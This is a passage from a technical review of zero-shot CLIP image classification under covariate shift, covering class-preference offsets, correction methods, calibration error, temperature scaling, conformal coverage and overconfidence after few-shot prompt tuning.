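The last product cancels in the softmax if every prompt has the same coordinate along u. If these coordinates differ, the classes whose prompts have larger ones get an advantage that grows with the image's coordinate along u.

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) attributes part of CLIP's class preference to one such direction, the line between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Subtracting each set's average from its embeddings removes that direction. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land in ten classes, this raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with a prompt written for the dataset and by 15.3 points with a generic prompt. On a set of flower photographs it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so the removed part must also contain something useful.

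Dominant directions can also accompany robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) found that in many CLIP image encoders a few coordinates have values far above the average, and some directions influence the class logits much more than the rest. The extreme coordinates occurred only in models that coped well with ImageNet's natural variants. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed these coordinates and made the models less robust. The most influential direction may be largely the one that all class prompts share, in which case most of its effect on the logits would be the same for every class and would cancel in the softmax.

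CLIP also predicts some classes too often without covariate shift. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran it on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, which are roughly balanced across the classes. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as belonged there. It tended to confuse the classes it predicted least often with similar ones. Keeping only the more confident predictions could make the imbalance worse, so uncertain images alone don't explain it.

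A change of style can make the preference extreme. DomainNet contains 345 classes in six styles, including photographs, paintings and rough line drawings called "quickdraw". Liang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *UMFC*, found that CLIP's image embeddings cluster by style and that its accuracy was 83.0% on photographs but 14.2% on quickdraw. It labelled about 30% of the quickdraw images "squiggle" or "line", whereas evenly spread predictions would give those two classes 0.6%. For paintings, it favored "paintcan" and "paintbrush". Here b reflects style, because the embedding encodes that the picture is a drawing and some class names happen to match that.

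Training can create such associations. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. A model that had seen several other styles but no DomainNet sketches classified 30.1% of the test sketches correctly. Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes lowered its accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes to 28.1%. When the added sketches came from classes not on the test list, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to link sketches with the classes it had seen sketched, which would explain why only sketches of listed classes lowered accuracy.

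CLIP's preference for certain classes also grows when images are corrupted. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's predictions were concentrated in fewer classes on images with severe frost than on clean images. In many of the errors, the true class had only slightly lower similarity than the predicted one. Their method treats any class within 0.03 of the top similarity as plausible. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.03 makes the top class about 20 times as probable, so a class can be close to the top in similarity and still get very little probability.

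### Corrections that test the explanation

If a fixed offset causes errors, then estimating it from unlabelled images and subtracting it should recover some accuracy. Domain Recentering with Confidence Calibration (DRC), the 2026 method by Seol and colleagues, subtracts an offset twice, first from the embedding and then from the logits:

1. It embeds each image and its mirror image and averages the two.
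2. It reduces the embeddings of the unlabelled target images to at most 16 dimensions and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes them as several overlapping clusters.
3. For each image, it averages the cluster means, weighted by the probability that the image belongs to each cluster. It subtracts a multiple of this average from the embedding and rescales the result to length one.
4. It computes the new posteriors and averages them over the target images, weighting each by one minus its normalised entropy, so that nearly flat posteriors count for little. The average is an estimate of how strongly the classifier prefers each class.
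5. It subtracts the logarithm of that estimate from the class's logit.

For example, if one class gets 40% of the weighted predictions and another gets 5%, the last step lowers the first class's logit by ln 8, or about 2.1, relative to the second. At τ = 0.01, a change of only 0.021 in similarity has the same effect.

On ten datasets that range from pets to satellite images, DRC raised average accuracy over zero-shot CLIP from 64.59% to 68.72% with a ViT-B/16 image encoder (4.13 points) and from 56.63% to 61.70% with a ResNet-50 (5.07 points). With ViT-B/16, the logit correction alone reached 68.35% and recentring alone reached 67.01%. Their separate gains add up to 6.2 points, more than the 4.13 points they achieved together, so the two methods probably remove much of the same preference.

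Some of the improvement may have other causes. Seol and colleagues took the zero-shot figures from an earlier paper, while DRC uses prompts written for each dataset and averages in the mirror images. They used labelled validation images to choose the number of clusters and the strength of recentring. The ten datasets also have different class lists, so they do not isolate covariate shift.

The ImageNet variants come closer to doing so, and on them the results are less impressive:

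| Image encoder | ImageNet | -V2 | -A | -R | -Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, gain in points | 1.83 | 1.95 | −0.18 | 0.49 | 3.85 |
| ResNet-50, gain in points | 2.31 | 2.53 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 4.46 |

DRC helped about as much on ordinary ImageNet photographs as on ImageNet-V2, and more than on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. On these datasets, it seems to remove mostly a preference that CLIP has even without a shift. Only the sketches gained clearly more than the unshifted photographs, which fits the idea that a sketch style adds its own offset.

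Huang and colleagues tested a logit correction alone on corrupted images. It keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities and lowers the logits of classes whose average is high. Accuracy rose from 61.14% to 67.06% on CIFAR-10-C, from 35.80% to 40.28% on CIFAR-100-C and from 24.52% to 28.07% on ImageNet-C. A fixed offset per class is therefore part of the problem. Most of the loss on ImageNet-C remained, however, since CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet is about 68%. Their full method, which also updates the image encoder, reached 36.08% on ImageNet-C. The rest of the loss presumably comes from errors that differ from image to image, or from information that the corruption destroyed.

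Han and colleagues, who regard label shift as the main problem, correct the logits in the opposite direction. Their method also estimates class frequencies from CLIP's own predictions, but it then multiplies each class's probability by its estimated frequency, which further raises the probabilities of the classes CLIP predicts frequently. Boosting the common class is right if 30% of the pictures really show squiggles, but the penalty is correct if the classes are balanced. Unlabelled predictions alone are not enough to tell which case applies, and benchmarks with balanced classes favor the penalty.

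Covariance-aware scoring, by Tamang and colleagues, deals with the dominant directions without estimating any class preference. As each image arrives, the method adds the product $ff^\top$ of its embedding f to a running matrix G. It then applies the transformation

$$M = (G + \gamma I)^{-1/2}$$

to both the image embedding and the vector that represents each class, and takes the cosine similarity of the results. Here I is the identity matrix and γ, set to 10, prevents instability while there are few images. In the inner product, a direction along which G is 100 times as large as along another gets about one hundredth of the weight. Finally, the method combines the new scores with the zero-shot ones, giving more weight to whichever has the lower entropy.

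The class vectors come from an earlier adaptation method, which builds them from the test images using CLIP's predictions as provisional labels. Compared with that method, the transformation raised average accuracy on the same kind of ten-dataset benchmark from 69.54% to 71.45% with ViT-B/16 and from 62.54% to 64.66% with ResNet-50. On four ImageNet variants, the gains were 1.63 and 1.27 points, respectively. Among the ten datasets, accuracy rose most on EuroSAT, by 6.0 and 8.7 points, and fell by 0.5 points with both encoders on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Gains across these datasets tended to be larger where a single direction accounted for more of the variance, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.70.

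This supports the view that dominant directions distort the scores, but it does not identify b as the cause. G contains the average image embedding, the variation within classes and the useful differences between classes, and the transformation suppresses all three. Tamang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their theory guarantees a gain. As with DRC, they report accuracy but not whether the corrected probabilities are more reliable.

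### Which shifts flatten and which mislead

The entropy measurements by Adachi and colleagues allow the most direct comparison between kinds of shift. They used one OpenCLIP model and the prompt "a photo of a [class name]". The last column assumes the usual 200 classes for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A:

| Images | Accuracy | Average entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 0.75 | 0.11 |
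| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9% | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Changed brightness | 54.8% | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Defocus blur | 28.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| Elastic distortion | 13.4% | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Glass blur | 11.8% | 2.70 | 0.39 |
| Reduced contrast | 17.9% | 3.25 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 3.77 | 0.55 |

Blur, noise and low contrast clearly flatten the posterior, but paintings and other renditions do not once the number of classes is taken into account. Entropy does not always rise with the error rate. Elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image, caused more errors than reduced contrast but left the posterior much sharper. These entropies are averages, and an average of 2.3 could come from a mixture of nearly flat posteriors and confident ones.

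Even Gaussian noise did not bring the posterior close to uniform. An entropy of 3.77 is equivalent to about 43 equally likely classes out of 1,000. Reports of near-uniform CLIP predictions can have a cause other than a change in the images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that CLIP's confidence almost matches that of a uniform guess on several datasets, but they computed it from raw cosine similarities, without CLIP's temperature. Without the temperature, the posterior would be nearly flat for ordinary photographs too.

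In that situation, entropy may barely change even when the predictions do. One of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers applies a softmax to 2,048 nearly equal similarities between the image and a set of visual concepts. Under severe corruption, the top concept changed in 91% of ImageNet images, but the entropy changed by less than 0.001.

Results on rough drawings suggest misleading offsets, because 30% of quickdraw images were labelled "squiggle" or "line" and correcting class preference helped on ImageNet-Sketch. Results on satellite images suggest the same, since Wang and colleagues found skewed predictions on EuroSAT and all three geometric corrections improved accuracy there. But these studies measured predicted classes and accuracy, not entropy, so they don't show how confident the wrong predictions were. A model could predict a few classes too often while giving them only slightly more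 probability than the others on each image.

No published study appears to measure λ and b separately for sketches or satellite images, either. A sketch of a dog has no matching photograph to compare it with, and ImageNet doesn't pair satellite images with ground-level photographs of the same land. Comparing the average embedding of each class across two styles would at least estimate the shared part of b. Even for corruptions, where matched pairs exist, the published figures give the cosine similarity or the entropy but don't separate the change in the logits into shrinkage and offset.

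## How well zero-shot confidence matches accuracy on shifted images

A flatter posterior on shifted images is appropriate if the classifier's accuracy has fallen to the same degree. Researchers check this by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled test sets. Papers seem to disagree about whether zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated, mostly because they used different models, class lists and images.

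### Two claims about CLIP

The claim that zero-shot confidence matches accuracy well goes back to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The paper found that the latest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, although earlier research had suggested that newer, more accurate networks gave less reliable probabilities. It also found that shift harmed their calibration less than that of older models. Zero-shot CLIP was one of the models that were well calibrated for their accuracy.

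Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers and found that the CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated. Those trained on 80 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on different subsets of LAION could also have similar accuracy but different calibration. Tu and colleagues point out that the 2021 result rested mainly on models OpenAI trained on its own 400 million pairs. Both claims can therefore be true, because OpenAI's CLIP models are fairly well calibrated but other models with the same design may not be.

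The amount of training data could matter because a model that closely fits a small dataset can lower its training loss further by inflating its logits. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended the comparison to 84 CLIP models and found that filtering the training data could improve accuracy and several kinds of robustness, but not calibration. Prompts written by a large language model also raised accuracy without improving calibration.

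A single model's calibration can vary with the test images. *Improving CLIP Robustness with Knowledge Distillation and Self-Training* (Laroudie, Bursuc and colleagues, 2023) reports the ECE of CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, combining several prompts per class. It was 1.83% on STL-10 and 5.87% on CIFAR-10. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so the class list is unlikely to explain the difference. The images are a likelier cause, since those in CIFAR-10 are 32 pixels wide and those in STL-10 are 96. The ECE was 10.88% on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes.

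The number of prompts also affects calibration, but not always in the same direction. On STL-10, using the best single prompt instead of several raised the ECE to 5.70%. *A Closer Look* found the opposite for five of OpenAI's models on ImageNet data, where one prompt gave a lower calibration error than 80. The results may differ because a single prompt tends to flatten the posterior, as the comparison of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP showed. This would improve calibration for a model that is overconfident on the test set and worsen it for one that is underconfident.

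Shortening the class list can also either lower or raise ECE. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports zero-shot ECEs on ten datasets using only the classes that prompt-tuning methods hold back for testing. The ECE on Caltech101 was 1.60%, compared with 5% to 6% in studies that used the full list. On EuroSAT it was 9.12%, compared with about 7%. The logits contain errors that depend on the class, so removing classes can remove the worst errors or give them more weight.

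### Current figures for CLIP ViT-B/16

Many recent papers use OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and the prompt "a photo of a [class]". In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang and colleagues measured this model's zero-shot ECE on eleven datasets and found an average of 4.33%. The lowest values were 1.98% on ImageNet, 2.08% on food and 2.24% on scenes. The highest were 8.24% on DTD (textures), 7.10% on EuroSAT (satellite images) and 5.91% on Caltech101.

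The model was 94% accurate on Caltech101, so high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* and found an average calibration error of 4.27%. Their error for Caltech101 was 5.07%, and their results for the other ten datasets were within 0.12 percentage points of the earlier figures.

Liang and colleagues also tested four ImageNet variants, with two image encoders:

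| Images | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.72% | 1.98% | 58.17% | 2.01% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.94% | 3.18% | 51.45% | 3.03% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.99% | 3.55% | 56.12% | 0.98% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.10% | 4.87% | 33.36% | 3.11% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.83% | 8.34% | 21.87% | 21.24% |

With ViT-B/16, accuracy was almost 21 points lower on sketches than on ordinary photographs, but the ECE was only 3 points higher. These ECEs imply that average confidence was at least 64.7% on the photographs and at most 51.0% on the sketches, so it fell along with accuracy. On the renditions of ImageNet-R, by contrast, average confidence was at least 70.4%, higher than on ImageNet. The shorter class list contributes to that, but the result is still a reason for caution about using confidence to detect shift, since a well-calibrated model's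 confidence need not fall if the model handles a new style well.

### Overconfident or underconfident

ECE does not indicate whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so for some of these sets the direction has to be inferred from other results. The easiest case is ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, with an ECE of 21.24% and an accuracy of 21.87%. Pure underconfidence would require an average confidence below 1%, which is hardly credible, so the error must be mostly overconfidence. If it is entirely overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 43%, roughly twice its accuracy. CLIP's ResNet-50 may well share some weaknesses with the ordinary ResNet-50 used to select these photographs, since the two have nearly the same architecture.

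Jiang and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 with methods that adapt the model during use and usually sharpen its posteriors. One method, TDA, refines predictions using stored features of earlier test images. On ImageNet-A, it left the predicted class unchanged for 90% of the images, and among those, average confidence rose by 8.8 points and the ECE by 8.6. If these predictions had started out underconfident, some of the added confidence would have brought them closer to their accuracy and lowered the ECE. The nearly equal increases suggest that most were already overconfident before TDA.

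On ImageNet-R, the same method lowered the ECE from 3.54% to 1.50% while accuracy rose by one point. More confidence helped there, so the zero-shot model was mostly underconfident. It is unclear whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, where TDA raised the ECE by 12 and 7 points. TDA could have made an overconfident model worse or pushed an underconfident one well past the right level.

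CLIP can also be underconfident on ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy exceeded confidence in most bins on Caltech101. On pet photographs, another sharpening method lowered the ECE from 4.45% to 2.73% with almost no change in accuracy, so CLIP was probably underconfident there too. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore not consistently overconfident under shift, though it often is on images that are hard for other networks.

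Underconfidence on ordinary images can make a shift look harmless. Hekler and Buettner (2025) found that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on data like their training data and better calibrated under shift. Suppose a model is underconfident by 4 points on ordinary photographs, and a shift lowers its accuracy by 15 points and its confidence by 10. It ends up overconfident by 1 point, so its calibration has improved even though its confidence fell less than its accuracy. This may be why CLIP's ResNet-50 had a lower ECE on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet.

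### Correcting the temperature with a few labelled images

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct confidence that is too high or too low overall. It divides all the logits by a number T, which for CLIP is the same as multiplying τ by T. The fitted T minimises the average of −ln p over a set of labelled images, where p is the probability of the correct class. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

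*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that researchers long tested such methods mostly on images from the same source as the calibration images. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) also tested images from other sources. They used 35 vision-language models, including SigLIP, FLAVA, BLIP and CLIP models trained on 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. They fitted T on half of ImageNet's validation photographs, then tested the models on the other half and also on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

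Before temperature scaling, some ImageNet-trained classifiers were better calibrated than the vision-language models. After scaling, the vision-language models' average ECE fell to about 0.05, while the ImageNet-trained models' average rose to 0.15. Scaling rarely worsens calibration much on images like those used to fit the temperature, so the rise presumably comes from the shifted sets.

The fitted temperature also carried over to other tasks:

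- **Other classes.** Fitting T on CIFAR-10's ten classes, or on DomainNet's photographs in 345 classes, substantially lowered the ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Average confidence then tracked accuracy across the models, with correlations above 0.90.
- **Broader or narrower classes.** A temperature fitted with labels such as "bag" worked for labels such as "backpack", and the reverse. It was somewhat less effective than one fitted at the right level of detail.
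- **Other prompts.** A temperature fitted with one prompt worked for the other human-written prompts and for machine-written ones.

The ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 randomly chosen calibration images, even on ImageNet, where a sample that small leaves most of the 1,000 classes without an image. So few images can be enough because the fit estimates only one number. Vector scaling, which has separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000 images.

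Tu and colleagues also fitted T without real images, using one generated picture per class. They had GPT-3 write descriptions of each class and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn these into pictures. On four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes, the average ECE across models fell from 0.17 to 0.07. For the hardest group, 17 kinds of living things, it fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

The same experiment suggests why a single temperature works so well. Before scaling, the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was 16.5 points on average, almost the same as the average ECE of about 17%. If the models had been overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, these errors would have partly cancelled in the gap but not in the ECE, making the gap smaller than the ECE. Most of the models were therefore either overconfident in nearly every bin or underconfident in nearly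 every bin, an error that one temperature can correct.

OpenAI's CLIP needs less correction. Its ViT-B/16 model had an average ECE of 4.98% on the four ImageNet variants without scaling, about the same as the 35 models reached with scaling, although the test sets differ. Scaling probably helps more with an OpenCLIP model trained on a small dataset.

### Why one temperature can fail

ViT-B/16 seems to be overconfident on ImageNet-A and underconfident on ImageNet-R. No single temperature can fix both, because flattening the posterior would improve calibration on ImageNet-A but worsen it on ImageNet-R. When Jiang and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on source images to TDA's predictions, the ECE fell from 15.21% to 8.27% on ImageNet-A but rose from 1.50% to 10.95% on ImageNet-R.

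Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition for calibration to survive covariate shift. Let S be the posterior that the model gives an image x. The true frequency of class y among all images with that posterior is the average of P(y|x) over them. Covariate shift does not change P(y|x) for any image, but it can change which images get the posterior S. A model's calibration therefore stays the same exactly when

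$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[P(y \mid x) \mid S\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[P(y \mid x) \mid S\right]$$

for every class and every posterior that occurs. The two sets of images can otherwise be as different as one likes. In one of their examples, the inputs move from being centred on −0.5 to being centred on +0.5, but the confidence and the true probability are both symmetric around zero, so the calibration error does not change at all.

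Suppose a wildlife camera takes equal numbers of clear and blurred pictures by day, and a classifier gives all of them a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 90% of the clear pictures and 70% of the blurred ones, so it is perfectly calibrated. At night, 90% of the pictures are blurred. Accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, and the classifier is now overconfident, although its accuracy on each kind of picture hasn't changed. A classifier that gave the clear pictures 0.9 and the blurred ones 0.7 would be calibrated both by day and at night. Its average confidence would fall from 0.80 to 0.72, and a user could treat that drop as a warning.

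Fitting a temperature by day would not help the first classifier, because two images with the same posterior before scaling still have the same posterior after it. A domain offset causes the same problem when it makes a wrong prediction about as confident as a right one, because temperature scaling then changes both confidences almost equally.

It is less certain why the temperature transfers better for CLIP. Tu and colleagues suggest that the line between familiar and unfamiliar classes is less sharp for models that can classify without task-specific training. The same may be true of image styles. An ImageNet classifier has learned from photographs much like those used to fit T, so a temperature that suits them may be far too low for sketches. CLIP learned from many kinds of web images, so if its logits are too large or too small on photographs, they are likely to be so on sketches too.

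Two results fit this explanation. In the study of 35 models, the distance between the calibration images and the test images, measured with a standard image-similarity score, was only weakly related to the ECE after scaling. In *A Closer Look*, temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered the calibration error of CLIP models even on ImageNet-A, while the other models showed no clear improvement. No one has tested the explanation directly, which would require training the same model with and without certain styles and comparing the fitted temperatures.

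### What an average over classes hides

ECE pools all classes, so errors in different classes can cancel out. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.7 on every image of two equally common classes, and is right 95% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 25 percentage points too low for the first class and 25 too high for the second.

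The comparison of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP by Sharma and Dutta shows how serious this can be under shift. Their lists of probable classes came from a method called conformal prediction. The version they relied on most works as follows:

1. The user chooses how often the list should contain the right class, here 90% of the time.
2. For each of n labelled calibration images, the method adds up the model's probabilities from the top class down to the correct one. The sum is high if the model ranks the correct class behind many plausible rivals.
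3. It sorts the sums and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, it adds up the probabilities in the same order and lists every class whose running sum does not exceed the threshold.

In the first example of a dog photograph, the probabilities for dog, cat and horse were 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.95, the list would contain only "dog", because adding "cat" would bring the sum to 0.98 (0.99 from the rounded figures), above the threshold. A flatter posterior gives a longer list.

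The share of lists that contain the right class is called the marginal coverage. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, it is guaranteed to be at least 90% on average, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. The guarantee ends when the images shift. Sharma and Dutta set the threshold on half of ImageNet's validation photographs and then measured coverage on the variants:

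| Images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.901 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.817 | 0.649 | 0.739 |

On sketches, coverage of about 0.86 looks like a modest loss. But for each of the three models there was at least one class whose lists almost never contained the right answer, so the worst coverage was about zero. This was more than a few unlucky classes. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would leave essentially no class below 0.70 if its true coverage were 0.90. In fact, 10% to 12% of the classes were below 0.70. (The share below 0.90, which was 41% to 44%, is less telling, since chance would put about 38% there.)

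Average coverage stays high because the easy images raise it. Coverage was 0.97 to 0.99 when the model's top prediction was right, since any non-empty list then includes the right class, but only 0.65 to 0.75 when the top prediction was wrong. CLIP classified 48% of the sketches correctly, so coverage of 0.98 on those and 0.75 on the rest gives 0.86 overall. A class that CLIP nearly always gets wrong has coverage near the lower figure or below it. In classes with coverage below 0.70, the right answer typically ranked between fifth and ninth.

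Results on ordinary photographs barely predicted which classes would fail on sketches. For CLIP, a class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of 0.70 with its accuracy on sketches but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Confidence on photographs was no better a predictor. Fitting a separate threshold for each class on photographs raised the lowest class coverage on photographs from about 0.20 to more than 0.50, but the lowest class coverage on sketches stayed at zero.

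Raising the overall coverage target to 0.999 increased coverage of CLIP's worst class only to 0.31, and the lists then averaged 453 of the 1,000 classes. Conf-OT, a method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores, brought overall coverage back to about 0.90, but coverage of the worst class stayed at zero. Larger models were more accurate, but 10% to 13% of their classes still had coverage below 0.70.

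Users can avoid some of the bad cases by accepting only short lists. When Sharma and Dutta kept only the sketches for which CLIP listed at most five classes, coverage was 0.88, but this excluded 53% of the sketches. This policy still gives no reliable answer for the difficult classes.

Only labelled sketches greatly improved coverage for the worst class. Fitting a separate threshold for each class on labelled sketches raised that coverage to 0.75. With 15 labelled images per class, or 15,000 in all, the worst coverage rose only to about 0.53, whereas 40 to 50 labelled images are enough to fit a single temperature.

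## Why fine-tuning on few labels makes CLIP overconfident under shift

Training on a few labelled images of each class can usually make CLIP more accurate on similar images. Training all the weights on so few images could destroy much of what the model learned in pretraining, so most methods keep both encoders fixed and train a small addition. Prompt learning replaces the words around each class name with trainable vectors. CoOp (Context Optimization), the usual baseline, replaces "a photo of a" with a handful of these vectors, which all classes share. Adapters instead change the encoders' outputs. CLIP-Adapter, for instance, passes embeddings through a small network and mixes the result with the originals.

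### How the gaps keep widening

Both kinds of method usually minimise cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a prediction that is already correct. With 1,000 classes, τ = 0.01 and all the wrong classes tied, a similarity gap of 0.07 gives the correct class a probability of 0.52 and a loss of 0.65. Widening the gap to 0.09 lowers the loss to 0.12, and a gap of 0.12 lowers it to 0.006.

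Widening the gaps between class scores increases the loss on misclassified training images, so these images limit how wide the gaps grow. But the fewer training images there are, the more easily a model can classify them all correctly, and once it does, nothing in the loss limits the gaps.

Prompt learning doesn't change τ, so the wider gaps must come from the class embeddings. Suppose training multiplies every difference between two class embeddings by a factor a. On a shifted image, this magnifies the effect of the blur or pencil lines as much as the effect of the object. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the top probability was 0.75 for the ordinary photograph and 0.28 for the shifted picture, where one wrong class was lifted. With a = 1.5, these rise to 0.99 and 0.85. Neither predicted class changes, but the wrong prediction now looks trustworthy. Real training also changes the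 directions of the class embeddings in useful ways, which can raise accuracy, though mainly on images like the labelled ones.

Measurements by Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, fit this account. They trained CoOp on 16 photographs from each ImageNet class and tested it on the ImageNet variants, here with a ViT-B/16 image encoder:

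| Images | Zero-shot accuracy | CoOp accuracy | Zero-shot ECE | CoOp ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.71% | 64.25% | 2.37% | 3.75% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.18% | 46.33% | 4.76% | 7.65% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.73% | 48.57% | 8.41% | 14.41% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98% | 74.48% | 3.56% | 0.64% |

CoOp gained 3.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whose images look like the training photographs, but less than one point on each of the other datasets. Its calibration still improved on ImageNet-R. Zero-shot CLIP is mostly underconfident there, so a general rise in confidence happened to help.

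Some adapters fared much worse. TIP-Adapter compares each test image with stored embeddings of the labelled images and adds the result to CLIP's logits. The version with further training had an accuracy of 26.64% and an ECE of 72.79% on sketches. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was above 99%. But MaPLe, which learns prompts for both encoders, was slightly better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the four variants, with an average ECE of 4.13% compared with 4.78%, and was also more accurate.

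MaPLe's calibration can still get worse if training goes on too long. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked it epoch by epoch on photographs of car models, training on some classes and testing on both those and unseen ones. At first, accuracy rose quickly while the logits stayed close to zero-shot CLIP's, and the ECE fell. Accuracy on the trained classes then levelled off, but the logits kept changing and the ECE began to rise. Late in training, accuracy on the unseen classes fell while their ECE kept rising. The images came from a single dataset, so the experiment shows confidence exceeding accuracy on new classes but doesn't test new image styles.

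*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that prompt-tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they were trained on and overconfident on new ones. Wider gaps between logits are justified where training has made the model more accurate, but sometimes the gaps do not widen enough, which leaves the model underconfident.

### Growth in the logit range, and three remedies

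Murugesan and colleagues traced the miscalibration to growth in the logit range, which is the highest logit for an image minus the lowest. Earlier work on conventional classifiers had attributed miscalibration to the norm, or length, of the logit vector. But adding the same positive constant to a set of positive logits increases the norm without changing the softmax, while multiplying them all by a number above 1 increases both the range and the top probability. CLIP's norm mostly reflects the similarity that all the classes share. In fine-tuned CLIP models with worse calibration, Murugesan and colleagues found that the norm had fallen and the range had grown.

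The logit range is only a rough measure of confidence. Lowering the logit of the least similar class increases the range but hardly affects the posterior, because that class already had almost no probability. The range tracks confidence well only if training widens most of the gaps between logits together.

Murugesan and colleagues proposed three ways to keep the range near that of zero-shot CLIP:

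- **Normalising during training.** For each labelled image, the method stretches or shrinks the logits to fit between the lowest and highest zero-shot logits for that image, and then computes the loss.
- **Penalising during training.** The loss rises whenever a logit falls outside the zero-shot limits, in proportion to how far outside it is.
- **Rescaling at test time.** The trained model stays as it is. For each test image, the method also runs zero-shot CLIP and rescales the new logits to the zero-shot range. In effect each image gets its own temperature, and the predicted class stays the same.

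The table gives the average ECE over the four ImageNet variants:

| Correction | CoOp, ResNet-50 | CoOp, ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Adapter, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.97% | 6.61% | 7.82% |
| Normalising in training | 10.19% | 4.35% | 12.53% |
| Penalty in training | 8.06% | 4.91% | 6.38% |
| Rescaling at test time | 7.82% | 4.90% | 4.38% |
| Zero-shot CLIP, for comparison | 7.18% | 4.78% | 4.78% |

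Rescaling at test time is the most dependable of the three. Normalising during training can fail because the loss depends only on the normalised logits, so training doesn't control the size of the raw logits, which the model uses afterwards. With CLIP-Adapter, the raw logits seem to have become too small. The ECE fell from 16.20% to 4.19% on ImageNet-A, where overconfidence was the problem, but rose from 4.77% to 16.57% on ImageNet-V2.

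Making the range too small worsens calibration. Halving the zero-shot range used for rescaling raised the ECE of CoOp with ResNet-50 from 7.82% to 24.44%. The zero-shot range works well for the shifted images because CoOp is about as accurate on them as zero-shot CLIP.

By the same reasoning, the remedies should worsen calibration where fine-tuning has greatly improved accuracy, and later tests support this. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* applied the two training-time remedies to CoOp on eleven datasets, training on some classes and holding out the rest. On the held-out classes, normalising lowered the average ECE from 12.45% to 7.14%, and the penalty lowered it to 5.20%. On the trained classes, the average ECE rose from 6.35% to 13.48% with normalising and to 9.27% with the penalty.

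On EuroSAT's satellite images, accuracy on the trained classes was 57% for zero-shot CLIP and 90% for CoOp with normalising, but the latter had an ECE of 37%. If that error was all underconfidence, CoOp's average confidence was about 53%, close to zero-shot CLIP's accuracy. A user who fixes the logit range at its zero-shot value assumes that accuracy has also stayed near its zero-shot value.

### CalShift

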